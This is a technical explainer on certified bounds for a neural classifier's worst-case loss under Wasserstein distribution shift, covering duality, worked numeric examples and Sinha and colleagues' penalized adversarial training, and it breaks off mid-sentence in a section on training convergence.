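# Certified bounds on a neural classifier's worst-case loss under distribution shift

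## What a certificate of distributional robustness claims

A certificate of distributional robustness is a computable upper bound on a machine-learning model's average loss that holds for every data distribution within a chosen distance of a reference distribution. Such bounds come from distributionally robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that seeks the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) dates the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. They trained classifiers against shifted versions of the data and computed a bound on the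 classifiers' average loss under any shift up to a certain size.

### Loss, samples and shifted data

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, one label from a fixed list. A neural classifier computes a score for every label and chooses the label with the highest score. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled example z = (x, y), where x is the input and y is the true label. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training usually uses cross-entropy instead, because its gradient shows how to improve θ. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.

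The expected loss under a distribution P, written E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)], is the average loss over examples Z drawn from P. Developers want to know the expected loss under P₀, the population the data came from, but they can't observe P₀ directly. They fit θ to a training sample and use the average loss on a separate test sample from the same source as an estimate. This estimate is good, but it only reflects the loss on examples that are likely under P₀. Two classifiers can agree on every image from the camera used to collect the data and disagree on images from another camera, so a low test loss does not guarantee a low loss on shifted data.

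Measured changes in performance on outside data vary widely, and in these examples the internal scores did not predict whether performance would fall or rise. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained heart-murmur detectors on children's recordings and measured their AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks an abnormal recording above a normal one (0.5 for guessing). The deep networks reached about 0.82 to 0.90 on held-out recordings from the same source. The best reached only 0.738 on a mixed collection, mostly from adults, but one network reached 0.985 on a third collection with a single recording protocol. A review of Parkinson's disease classifiers, *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, lists a voice model whose AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on outside data and a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4%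 to 98.2%.

### Moving probability mass

Bounding the loss under a distribution shift requires a measure of the shift's size. This measure is built from a transport cost c(z, z′), which assigns a value to moving one unit of probability from example z to example z′. For classifiers, Sinha and colleagues set this value to the squared Euclidean distance between the two inputs, or to infinity if the label changes.

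A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a plan for turning one into the other. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand: the plan lists how much sand goes from each place in the old pile to each place in the new one. Formally it is a joint distribution M of a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z on its own follows P and Z′ on its own follows Q. The Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

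W(P, Q) = min over couplings M of E_M[c(Z, Z′)]

For example, suppose the original distribution puts a quarter of its mass on each of the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new one puts a quarter on each of 2, 3, 4 and 5, all with the same label. One plan moves every point up by 1, for an average squared distance of 1. Another leaves 2, 3 and 4 in place and moves the mass at 1 to 5, so a quarter of the mass moves a squared distance of 16, for an average of 4. No plan has a smaller average than the first, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

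The new distribution has mass at 5, where the old one had none. The main reason for measuring shifts by transport is that it allows such new points. Divergences such as Kullback–Leibler compare the probabilities that two distributions give to the same points, and a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample contains only reweightings of the examples in that sample. Sinha and colleagues note that a Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over inputs that are not in the sample.

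### The certificate as an inequality

Fix a reference distribution P and a budget ρ, the average transport cost that an imagined adversary may spend. The Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ, and the worst-case loss is the highest expected loss over that set. A certificate is a number C, which depends on θ, P and ρ, such that

E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ C for every Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ

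Suppose that in the example above the classifier labels inputs below 5 correctly and all others incorrectly. It makes no errors on the reference distribution. With a budget of ρ = 1, the adversary can shift every point up by 1, which produces an error rate of 25%. It can do better by leaving 1 and 2 alone, moving 4 to 5 at a squared distance of 1, and moving three quarters of the mass at 3 to 5 at a squared distance of 4. Moving three quarters of the mass means that inputs of that kind arrive shifted three times out of four. The average squared distance is (1 + 0.75 × 4)/4 = 1, which uses the whole budget, and the error rate is 1.75/4, or 43.75%. No distribution in the ball has a higher error rate, because this adversary moves the points closest to 5 first. For the zero-one loss, then, 0.5 is a valid certificate, 0.4375 is the tightest possible one, and 0.4 is not a valid certificate.

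The inequality holds for one set of parameters θ, so retraining the network requires computing a new bound. It bounds the average loss, so C can be small even when the loss on a few inputs is very large. The guarantee covers future data only if their distribution lies within the budget ρ of the reference. The proof does not show that it will, so a user who cannot justify this assumption on other grounds does not know whether the bound applies.

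Some certificates also have a probability of failure. The main theorem of Sinha and colleagues assumes a loss with a known upper limit, and its bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where the user chooses t. At t = 5 the chance of failure is below 0.7%, but a larger t makes the bound looser. Whether the bound fails depends on the random draw of the training sample. If it does not fail, it holds simultaneously for every distribution in the ball, all parameters θ and all budgets ρ. Covering all θ matters because developers choose θ after seeing the data, so a guarantee for one θ fixed in advance would not cover the trained network.

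### Training sample, test sample, population

The ball can be centred on any of three distributions, and the resulting certificates differ in strength even when their formulas are almost the same.

A certificate for distributions around the training sample is deterministic. Duality, the subject of the next section, turns the worst-case loss into a computation on individual examples. At one particular budget, the result equals the worst-case loss exactly, provided that the computation finds the true maximum for each example. But the certificate covers only distributions near the examples used to train the network, where its loss is likely to be unusually low.

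A certificate around the test sample is also deterministic, and the network was not trained on those examples. Sinha and colleagues propose using it to examine how sensitive a trained network is on a particular set of labelled inputs. The certificate still applies only to the neighbourhood of those inputs, and another test sample from the same source would give a different number.

When most people hear that a classifier is certifiably robust, they think of the population certificate. It covers every distribution within ρ of P₀, but it has a probability of failure and includes an extra term for the difference between sample and population. That term depends on the number of examples and on how rich the class of networks is. Sinha and colleagues warn that it may make the bound too large for practical use where security is critical. They left the term out when they plotted their certificate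 against measured worst-case losses.

Another way to cover the population is to make the ball around the sample large enough to contain P₀ with high probability. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) builds its guarantees this way. Part of the radius then accounts for sampling error, and only the remainder covers a shift away from the population. A ball just large enough to contain P₀ therefore certifies the loss on P₀ but gives no guarantee for shifts beyond it.

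### Why surviving an attack is weaker

An attack is a search for damaging perturbations. When it succeeds in raising the loss, it has found one distribution in the ball with that loss, and therefore

loss under the attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certificate

If the attack does little harm, the worst case may still be bad, because the search may have missed it. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU unit, so no efficient method is likely to succeed in general. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the relation between attacks and certificates in terms of accuracy. Every attack gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, while a certified method gives a lower limit that holds against all attacks.

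In the four-point example, an attack that moves only whole examples underestimates the worst-case error. It moves 4 to 5 but then has too little budget left to move 3, so it finds an error rate of 25% instead of 43.75%. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, found that existing attacks have this restriction because they send all of a data point's mass to one place. They added a step that decides how to divide the mass, though the result is still a lower bound on the worst-case error.

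Approximations of the worst-case loss are not certificates either. For example, the gradient of the loss at the data points gives a fast estimate, but Chu (2026) points out in *Concave Certificates* that this estimate is accurate only as the radius shrinks to zero and does not bound the worst-case loss from above.

### Average and pointwise budgets

Papers often state the size of the ball as a radius ε with an order p. If d is the distance between two examples and dᵖ is the transport cost, the Wasserstein distance of order p, written Wₚ, is the p-th root of the lowest average cost over all transport plans. A radius ε therefore corresponds to a budget ρ = εᵖ. When p = 2, for example, a radius of 0.5 is a budget of 0.25.

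At p = 1 the adversary must keep the average distance within ε, and at p = 2 the average squared distance within ε². As p grows, long moves count more heavily. Kuhn and colleagues explain that in the limit p = ∞ only the longest move counts, however little probability mass is moved that far, so no input can move farther than ε. This is the pointwise attack of ordinary adversarial robustness research, in which an attacker may change each image by at most a fixed amount. With p = 1 or 2, a distributional attack is limited only on average. Bai and colleagues explain that such an attack barely moves images near the decision boundary, which allows it to move more distant images farther.

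For any two distributions, Wₚ never decreases as p increases, because by Jensen's inequality the p-th root of an average of p-th powers never decreases either. A distribution within ε at p = 2 is therefore also within ε at p = 1, so the ball at p = 1 is larger. Chu states that, at equal ε, the worst-case loss at a lower order is therefore at least as high as at a higher one. The table shows this for the four points 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the classifier that errs from 5 upwards.

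| Order p | Limit at ε = 1 | Distance to 2, 3, 4, 5 | Distance to 1, 2, 3, 6 | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average distance at most 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 58.3% |
| 2 | average squared distance at most 1 | 1 | 1 | 43.75% |
| ∞ | every distance at most 1 | 1 | 2 | 25% |

Moving a single point from 4 to 6 is a small shift at p = 1, uses the whole budget at p = 2, and exceeds the limit at p = ∞. A certificate for p = 2 therefore also covers pointwise attacks of the same ε, but a certificate against pointwise attacks leaves most distributional attacks uncovered. Two certificates with the same ε but different p are also not directly comparable. Measuring how wide the gap is on trained networks requires experiments with attacks, which a later section covers.

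### Shifts outside the ball

Because the distance between examples with different labels is infinite, the ball excludes mislabelled data and classes absent from the reference. Every distribution in the ball must also have the same share of each class as the reference, so a clinic with twice the proportion of sick patients lies outside it at any finite radius. For the same reason, enlarging a ball around the sample usually can't make it contain the population. A sample's class frequencies seldom match the population's exactly, and when they differ, the distance between the two distributions is infinite.

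Inside the ball, an input keeps its label however far the adversary moves it. This is reasonable for small moves, but when the constraint limits only the average distance, a few inputs may move far enough that their labels no longer fit. Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until their network classified it as a 3, and they judged the mistake reasonable to the human eye. The worst-case loss still counts it as an error, so part of a high worst-case loss may be unavoidable for any classifier.

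Euclidean distance between pixels is also a poor guide to which changes are natural. A photograph and a sketch of the same dog are far apart in pixels, and the certificates' budgets are small. Sinha and colleagues promise only "small to moderate" robustness and have imperceptible changes in mind, so such a certificate would not normally cover a shift from photographs to sketches. A classifier can still do well on a shift outside the ball. In Kutlu and Çolak's heart-sound study, detectors transferred well where normal and abnormal recordings were easy to tell apart in the new collection, and the closeness of the two collections' centres did not explain this success.

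## Deriving the certificate from duality

The worst-case loss is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, so no direct search can cover them all. Duality makes the problem easier by replacing its constraint with a penalty. The original problem limits the adversary to at most ρ units of transport, while the dual problem removes that limit and subtracts a penalty γ from the loss for each unit.

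Under a limit, all examples compete for one shared budget. Under a price they don't, so the adversary can deal with each example separately. The best it can do with an example z is the robust surrogate:

φ_γ(z) = max over z′ of [ℓ(z′) − γc(z, z′)]

We omit the parameters θ from the notation because they stay fixed here. The inner problem is to find the maximizing z′. Leaving z in place incurs no penalty, so the surrogate is never lower than the ordinary loss ℓ(z). When γ is high, the surrogate stays close to the ordinary loss because few moves raise the loss by more than the penalty. Lowering γ lets the adversary move examples farther, which raises the surrogate.

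The duality theorem states that, for every budget ρ > 0,

max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(Z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E_P[φ_γ(Z)]}

The left side is the worst-case loss. On the right, the only unknown is the number γ, and the only distribution is the reference P. If P is the empirical distribution of n examples, E_P[φ_γ(Z)] is the average of the surrogate over those examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) says the theorem matters mainly because it reduces the problem to a single unknown number, provided that one can compute the expected surrogate.

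A certificate needs only weak duality, which means that the left side is at most the right side. The proof takes a few lines. Strong duality means that the two sides are equal, and it is harder to prove.

### Why the bound holds

Take any distribution Q in the ball, and any coupling M of P and Q whose average cost is at most ρ. Under M, an example Z drawn from P moves to a point Z′ that follows Q. Subtract γ times the cost inside the average and add it back outside:

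E_Q[ℓ(Z′)] = E_M[ℓ(Z′) − γc(Z, Z′)] + γE_M[c(Z, Z′)]

The first average on the right concerns the loss, net of the charge, when Z moves to one particular Z′. The surrogate φ_γ(Z) is the maximum of that net loss over all destinations, so it is at least as large. The average cost is at most ρ, and γ is not negative. Therefore

E_Q[ℓ(Z′)] ≤ E_M[φ_γ(Z)] + γρ = E_P[φ_γ(Z)] + γρ

The last step holds because φ_γ(Z) depends only on Z, which follows P. Q was an arbitrary member of the ball, so the right side is an upper bound for the whole ball and therefore a certificate.

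This argument does not require the loss to be convex, continuous or differentiable, so it applies to neural networks. It also holds for every γ ≥ 0, so a poor choice of γ loosens the certificate without invalidating it. A user can therefore compute the bound at several values of γ and keep the lowest. Sinha and colleagues use this freedom to fix γ instead of prescribing ρ, and obtain a bound that is valid at any budget.

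The proof requires the number used for each surrogate to be at least as large as the true maximum. If a search for the worst z′ stops too early, the computed total may be lower than the worst-case loss and so fail to bound it. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, state weak duality for any function φ that satisfies φ(z) + γc(z, z′) ≥ ℓ(z′) for every pair of points. The surrogate is the smallest such function, but any larger one also gives a certificate. This is useful for networks, where the exact maximum is often too hard to compute.

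Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the same slack in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*. They write the transport penalty as a maximum over linear functions, then swap the order of a maximum and a minimum, which cannot lower the result. This gives a finite convex optimization problem whose optimal value is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, even when the loss function does not meet the conditions that make the bound exact. Kuhn and colleagues extend weak duality from averages to a family of risk measures that can give large losses extra weight.

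The proof also shows where a certificate loses precision. For any Q in the ball and any coupling M within budget,

certificate − E_Q[ℓ(Z′)] = E_M[φ_γ(Z) − ℓ(Z′) + γc(Z, Z′)] + γ(ρ − E_M[c(Z, Z′)])

Both terms on the right are nonnegative. The first measures how much worse the adversary's moves are than the best moves for the given γ, and the second is γ times the unused part of the budget. Blanchet and Murthy show that the certificate equals the worst-case loss, and Q attains it, exactly when both terms are zero. If γ is positive, this requires every example to move to a solution of its inner problem and the total transport cost to equal ρ.

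### A worked example

Suppose the data are 1 and 2, each with probability 1/2. The loss is ℓ(z) = z² and the transport cost is the squared distance. Without any shift, the average loss is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5.

With γ = 2, the adversary maximizes z² − 2(z − 1)² for the data point 1. The maximum is at z = 2, where the loss is 4, the penalty is 2 and the surrogate is 2. For the data point 2, the maximum is at z = 4, where the loss is 16, the penalty is 8 and the surrogate is 8. The adversary doubles each point, and the average surrogate is 5.

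The moves have squared distances of 1 and 4, which average 2.5. This average is the achieved budget, written ρ̂, and it results from solving the inner problems at γ = 2. The certificate at this budget is 2 × 2.5 + 5 = 10. The shifted distribution, with half its mass at 2 and half at 4, has an average loss of (4 + 16)/2 = 10. It lies in the ball of budget 2.5, so the worst-case loss over that ball is at least 10. The certificate shows that it is also at most 10, so it is exactly 10.

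The same reasoning works for other losses and costs. At a solution of the inner problem, the loss equals the surrogate plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaged over the data, the loss after the moves is E_P[φ_γ(Z)] + γρ̂, where ρ̂ is the average cost of the moves. This equals the certificate at budget ρ̂, so the certificate is exact at that budget whenever the computation finds true maxima. The argument needs only weak duality and the distribution of the moved data, which attains the bound. Sinha and colleagues prove the corresponding equality for their certificate around the training sample.

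The table compares certificates at three penalties with the true worst-case loss at other budgets. By the triangle inequality, moving the data by an average squared distance of ρ can raise their root mean square from √2.5 to at most √2.5 + √ρ. Multiplying all points by the same factor reaches this limit, so the worst-case loss in this example is (√2.5 + √ρ)².

| Penalty γ | Average surrogate | Achieved budget | Certificate at ρ = 0.1 | Certificate at ρ = 2.5 | Certificate at ρ = 10 |
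|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 18 | 63 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 10 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 7.65 | 11.25 | 22.5 |
| True worst case | | | 3.6 | 10 | 22.5 |

Each certificate is exact at its achieved budget and too high at the others. With γ = 2, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 5.2, which is 44% above the true value of 3.6. At ρ = 10 the bound is 25, which is 11% above the true value of 22.5. Raising γ to 6 gives exactly 3.6 at ρ = 0.1, because the adversary then multiplies each point by only 1.2 and uses a budget of 0.1. But the same γ gives 63 at ρ = 10, nearly three times the true value.

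### A straight line above a concave curve

Let V(ρ) be the worst-case loss at budget ρ. V never decreases, because a larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one. V is also concave, meaning that each equal addition to the budget raises the loss by no more than the one before. If the adversary follows a plan with cost at most ρ₁ half the time and a plan with cost at most ρ₂ the other half, the mixture's cost is at most the average of ρ₁ and ρ₂, and its loss is the average of the two losses. Since this holds for every such pair of plans, the worst-case loss at the average budget is at least the average of V(ρ₁) and V(ρ₂), as concavity requires.

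For a fixed γ, the certificate γρ + E_P[φ_γ(Z)] is a straight line in ρ, with slope γ and intercept equal to the average surrogate. By weak duality, the line is never below the curve V. It touches V at the achieved budget, where the certificate is tight. Because V is concave, the certificate loosens as ρ moves away from that budget in either direction. In the quadratic example with γ = 2, the vertical gap between the line and V is (√ρ − √2.5)².

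At ρ = 0, the line for γ = 2 has a height of 5, twice the ordinary loss of 2.5. A certificate with a fixed γ therefore need not approach the ordinary loss as the permitted shift shrinks to zero. A tight guarantee for very small shifts requires recomputing the surrogates at a higher γ. Plots of certificates for trained networks often use a single γ for the whole line, so the bounds they show may be loose at small shifts.

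Where the line is tangent to the curve, γ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget. At ρ = 2.5 the slope is 2, so an extra 0.1 of budget should add about 0.2 to the worst-case loss. This agrees with the formula, which gives V(2.6) as about 10.2.

For a given ρ, the achieved budget ρ̂ also shows how to improve γ. The certificate is convex in γ, with slope ρ − ρ̂ wherever each inner problem has only one solution. Raising γ will lower the certificate if ρ̂ is greater than ρ, and lowering γ will do so if ρ̂ is less than ρ. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove that the adversary's moves never get longer as γ increases, so a user can find the best γ by bisection. Each trial requires solving the inner problem again for every example, which takes most of the computation for a network.

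### Why the best penalty leaves no gap

Each γ therefore gives the exact worst-case loss at some budget. Strong duality is the converse, that every positive budget has such a γ. For a finite sample and a finite worst-case loss, this follows because the worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget.

Since V is concave, for any budget ρ > 0 some straight line touches V at ρ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let γ be the slope of this line, which can't be negative because V never decreases. The line's height at zero budget is the largest value of V(r) − γr over all budgets r. This is the highest loss, minus a penalty of γ per unit of transport, that an adversary can reach with no limit on total transport. As explained above, such an adversary can solve the inner problem for each example separately, so the height equals the average surrogate E_P[φ_γ(Z)]. The line is therefore the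 certificate for γ, and at ρ it equals the worst-case loss.

In *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) turn this picture into a general proof. The Legendre transform finds the height of the touching line from its slope. Applying it twice to the curve, with the appropriate signs, recovers the curve at every positive budget. For a continuous reference distribution, the difficult step is solving the inner problem separately at every point, because the infinitely many choices must together form a valid joint distribution. Zhang and colleagues call the condition for this the interchangeability principle. They prove that the dual formula holds at all positive budgets if and only if this principle holds.

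Strong duality also holds when the inner problem has several solutions. In the earlier example, the data points are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the classifier errs on inputs of 5 and above, and the worst-case error at ρ = 1 is 43.75%. With γ = 1/4, moving 4 to 5 raises the error by 1 and incurs a penalty of 1/4, so the surrogate at 4 is 0.75. Moving 3 to 5 raises the error by 1 and incurs a penalty of 1, so moving it and leaving it in place both give a surrogate of 0. Moving 1 or 2 to 5 would incur a penalty of more than 1, so those points stay in place and their surrogates are also 0. The average surrogate is 0.75/4 = 0.1875, and the certificate at ρ = 1 is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, which equals the worst-case error.

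Because the two options for 3 are tied at γ = 1/4, the adversary can use any budget from 0.25, if 3 stays, to 1.25, if all of its mass moves. The certificate's line coincides with the curve between these budgets. A budget of 1 is three quarters of the way from 0.25 to 1.25, so the adversary moves three quarters of the mass at 3. Blanchet and Murthy's general rule for worst-case probabilities is that when the budget falls between the amounts used by two tied options, the adversary randomizes between them in the proportion that uses it up.

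Gao and Kleywegt base their proof of strong duality on this kind of mixing. At the best γ, the budget ρ usually lies between the smallest and largest amounts of transport that solutions of the inner problems can use. A suitable mixture of the plans with these two amounts then uses exactly ρ and leaves no duality gap. They also show that if a worst-case distribution exists for N equally weighted examples, there is one that splits the mass of at most one example and so occupies at most N + 1 points. In the four-point example, only the mass at 3 is split.

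### Conditions and history of the theorem

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved strong duality in 2015 for a cost equal to a distance (p = 1) and a reference distribution that weights all sample points equally. They also required the set of possible inputs to be convex and the loss to be the maximum of finitely many concave functions. The cross-entropy of a deep network does not generally have this form, so their exact result does not cover the setting of Sinha and colleagues.

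Two papers removed most of these restrictions in April 2016. Blanchet and Murthy allow any reference distribution on a very broad class of spaces, and any cost that is lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never higher than the limit of its values nearby. Their loss must have a finite average under the reference distribution and be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never lower than the limit of its values nearby. The zero-one loss is upper semicontinuous if inputs exactly on the decision boundary count as errors. Gao and Kleywegt proved a very similar theorem for costs equal to a distance raised to a power p ≥ 1. Blanchet and Murthy describe that work as independent, and remark that its proof seems to assume the space is locally compact. Some spaces of random processes are not locally compact, but the space of images of a fixed size is, so the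 objection does not affect image classifiers.

Sinha and colleagues take the theorem from Blanchet and Murthy and add their own proof for continuous, convex costs. Later work made the conditions easier to check or removed them. *A Unified Theory of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) considers balls around a discrete distribution and gives two convex problems of finite size, a maximization that finds a worst-case distribution and a minimization suited to training. Zhang and colleagues need only measurability conditions on the loss and cost, which functions used in practice almost always satisfy. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) restates the formula for a discrete reference distribution with unequal weights.

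In classification, changing a label has infinite transport cost. The 2016 theorem of Blanchet and Murthy assumes finite costs, but Zhang and colleagues allow infinite ones. Weak duality still holds because a coupling with finite average cost changes labels with probability zero. The surrogate for an image then involves only images with the same label.

The equality can fail at ρ = 0. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a single data point at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. With no budget the worst-case loss is 0, but any positive budget raises it to 1. The dual formula is continuous in ρ, so it also gives 1 at ρ = 0, which makes the certificate valid there but not tight.

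Even when the equality holds, the ball may contain no worst distribution. Suppose all the data are at 0, the transport cost is the distance moved, and the loss is zero up to a distance of 1 and then grows by 1 per unit of distance. Moving a fraction ρ/r of the mass to a distance r > 1 uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of ρ(1 − 1/r). This average approaches ρ as r grows but never reaches it. The worst-case loss is then the least upper bound of the losses in the ball, and the dual formula still gives it, here with γ = 1.

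The worst-case loss can be infinite when the loss grows faster than the transport cost. With squared loss and a cost equal to plain distance, an adversary can move a fraction ρ/r of the mass from 0 to r, which costs ρ and produces an average loss of ρr. Since r has no limit, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive budget, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out. The surrogate is also infinite at every γ, so no finite certificate exists. Gao and Kleywegt state the general condition in terms of a growth rate, which is the limiting ratio of the increase in loss to the transport cost as moves get longer. When the growth rate is finite, any γ above it gives a finite surrogate at each example. In the quadratic example the growth rate is 1, which is why every γ in the table is greater than 1. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an adversary restricted to valid images cannot make arbitrarily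 long moves. A continuous loss then has a finite surrogate at any γ.

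## Training against the penalized worst case

The duality bound holds for any parameters θ, but for a network trained in the ordinary way it may be too high to be useful. Sinha and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2018) train the network to lower the bound. They fix γ in advance, so the term γρ does not depend on θ and training only has to reduce the average robust surrogate over the training sample.

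### The training loop

Each update of the network has three steps:

1. Draw an example (x, y) from the training data.
2. Starting from x, use gradient ascent to climb the inner objective g(x′) = ℓ(θ; x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖². Call the end point x̂.
3. Change θ by a small step that lowers the loss at the perturbed example (x̂, y).

The label stays the same throughout. Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps per update in their experiments. They report that training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other methods that train on perturbed inputs.

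The third step treats x̂ as a constant, although the maximizer of g changes with θ. A small change in θ moves the maximizer slightly, but this has almost no effect on the maximum value because g is flat there. The gradient of the surrogate with respect to θ is therefore the gradient of the ordinary loss at x̂, and training does not require differentiating through the ascent.

At the maximizer, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the penalty:

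∇ₓℓ(θ; x̂, y) = 2γ(x̂ − x)

So each input moves a distance equal to the steepness of the loss at x̂ divided by 2γ.

Projected-gradient adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues proposed in 2017, has the same outer loop but a different inner problem. It maximizes the loss alone over all x′ within a distance ε of x, projecting the point back into that ball after each ascent step. The limit ε applies to each input separately, and most inputs move nearly that far. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) measured such perturbations under a per-pixel limit and found that about 80% of pixels changed by more than 90% of the limit.

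The penalized inner problem can also be easier to solve. The projected-gradient method maximizes the raw loss inside the ball, and for a neural network that loss may have many peaks. The penalty in g adds downward curvature in every direction, and a strong enough penalty leaves only one peak.

### Why the price is fixed and the budget is not

Training against a prescribed budget ρ would require finding the best γ again after every update to the network. It would also bring back the shared budget that duality removed. Worse, the best γ for the chosen ρ might be so small that g has several peaks. Sinha and colleagues therefore fix γ instead of ρ. Training then determines the achieved budget ρ̂, and a developer who finds it too small has to retrain with a lower γ.

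Bai, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed penalty is optimal for some budget but may be far from optimal for the budget a user cares about. They are right, but the certificate at that budget is still valid, only looser.

Other work keeps the budget fixed. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) shows that, for a smoothed version of the dual problem and a large enough budget, the best penalty lies between zero and a computable upper limit. An algorithm can then adjust the penalty and the model parameters together. But the interval starts at zero, so the best penalty may be too low to make the original inner problem easy.

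### The condition for a single peak

Gradient ascent stops where the slope is zero, which may be at the top of a minor peak. A certificate needs the highest one.

Suppose the gradient of the loss in the input is L-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two inputs it changes by at most L times the distance between them. The second derivative of the loss is then at most L in any direction. The penalty γ‖x′ − x‖² has a second derivative of 2γ in every direction, so the second derivative of g is at most L − 2γ. If γ is greater than L/2, this is negative everywhere, and g is strongly concave with constant

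λ = 2γ − L

A strongly concave function has exactly one maximum. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to it, reducing the error by at least a fixed factor at every step.

Sinha and colleagues state the threshold as L instead of L/2 because their version covers every cost that is 1-strongly convex, meaning its second derivative is at least 1 in all directions. The plain squared distance is 2-strongly convex, so half the penalty is enough.

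For some costs, raising γ does not guarantee a single peak. Plain distance, the cost for p = 1, does not curve along a straight line leading away from x. The square of the largest pixel change depends only on the pixel that has changed most. Subtracting a multiple of either cost therefore does not add downward curvature in all directions. For the largest-pixel cost, Sinha and colleagues propose a heuristic that alternates a gradient step on the loss with an exact step on the penalty.

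For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number x and gives the positive label a score of 4x. If the true label is positive, its logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−4x)). The second derivative is 16s(1 − s), where s is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. Since s(1 − s) is at most 1/4, L = 4 and the condition is γ > 2.

Suppose the only data point is x = 0.9, where the ordinary loss is 0.027. With γ = 3, the maximizer is 0.881 and the surrogate is 0.028. Because g is strongly concave, no other point gives a higher value.

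### Correcting for an unfinished search

In practice gradient ascent stops after a limited number of steps, slightly below the maximum. Strong concavity limits the shortfall. For every x′,

g(x′) ≤ g(x̂) + ∇g(x̂)·(x′ − x̂) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x̂‖²

The right side is a quadratic function of x′ that peaks at x′ = x̂ + ∇g(x̂)/λ. Inserting this point gives

φ_γ(x) ≤ g(x̂) + ‖∇g(x̂)‖²/(2λ)

Adding the last term to the computed value therefore gives a valid upper bound on the surrogate, however early the search stops. In the logistic example with γ = 3, λ is 2. If the search takes no steps and returns x̂ = 0.9, the slope of g there is −0.106, so the correction is 0.106²/4, or about 0.003. The resulting bound is 0.030, while the true surrogate is 0.028.

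The certificate formula of Sinha and colleagues uses the exact surrogate, so a value computed with finitely many steps is a proven bound only after this correction. Computing the correction requires a proved value of L, because λ depends on L.

### What goes wrong below the threshold

With γ = 1, the same inner problem has two peaks. Ascent from x = 0.9 reaches the nearer peak, at x = 0.830, and returns 0.031. The higher peak, where g = 0.413, is at x = −1.073, far inside the region where the classifier is wrong.

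| Penalty γ | Surrogate from gradient ascent | True surrogate | Computed number at ρ = 1 | Valid bound at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.413 | 1.03 | 1.41 |

The true worst-case loss at ρ = 1 is about 1.14, so the number computed at γ = 1 is too low to be a certificate. For example, moving about 26% of the mass from 0.9 to −1.073 and leaving the rest in place gives an average squared distance of 1 and an average loss of 1.13, which exceeds that number.

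This error can't be detected from the computation, because the ascent converges to a point where the gradient is zero, just as in the valid case.

Checking the curvature at the data point does not reveal the higher peak elsewhere either. At x = 0.9 the second derivative of g is 0.41 − 2 = −1.59, so g is concave near the data point. This matters because Sinha and colleagues chose γ for their networks without first proving a value of L. They describe computing second derivatives at the training points as an approximate way to verify concavity. For a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a γ of about 0.37 and found strong concavity for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and they no longer claimed a guarantee. Even the first result is strong evidence rather than proof, because 2% of the images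 failed the check and the check covers only the curvature at the images themselves.

A search that misses the global maximum does less harm during training, because the network still learns from damaging perturbations even if they are not the worst ones. Sinha and colleagues say that when γ is small, their method becomes a heuristic like other forms of adversarial training. A developer can also train with a low γ and compute the certificate with a higher one, because the duality bound does not depend on how the parameters were found.

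### Convergence of training

Above the threshold, Sinha and colleagues prove that the outer loop converges too. Let F(θ) be the average surrogate. Their theorem assumes that the gradients of the loss change smoothly with both the input and the parameters, and that the random choice of examples adds noise with variance at most σ² to the gradient of F. If each inner search ends within ε of its maximum value, then after T updates with a suitable step size

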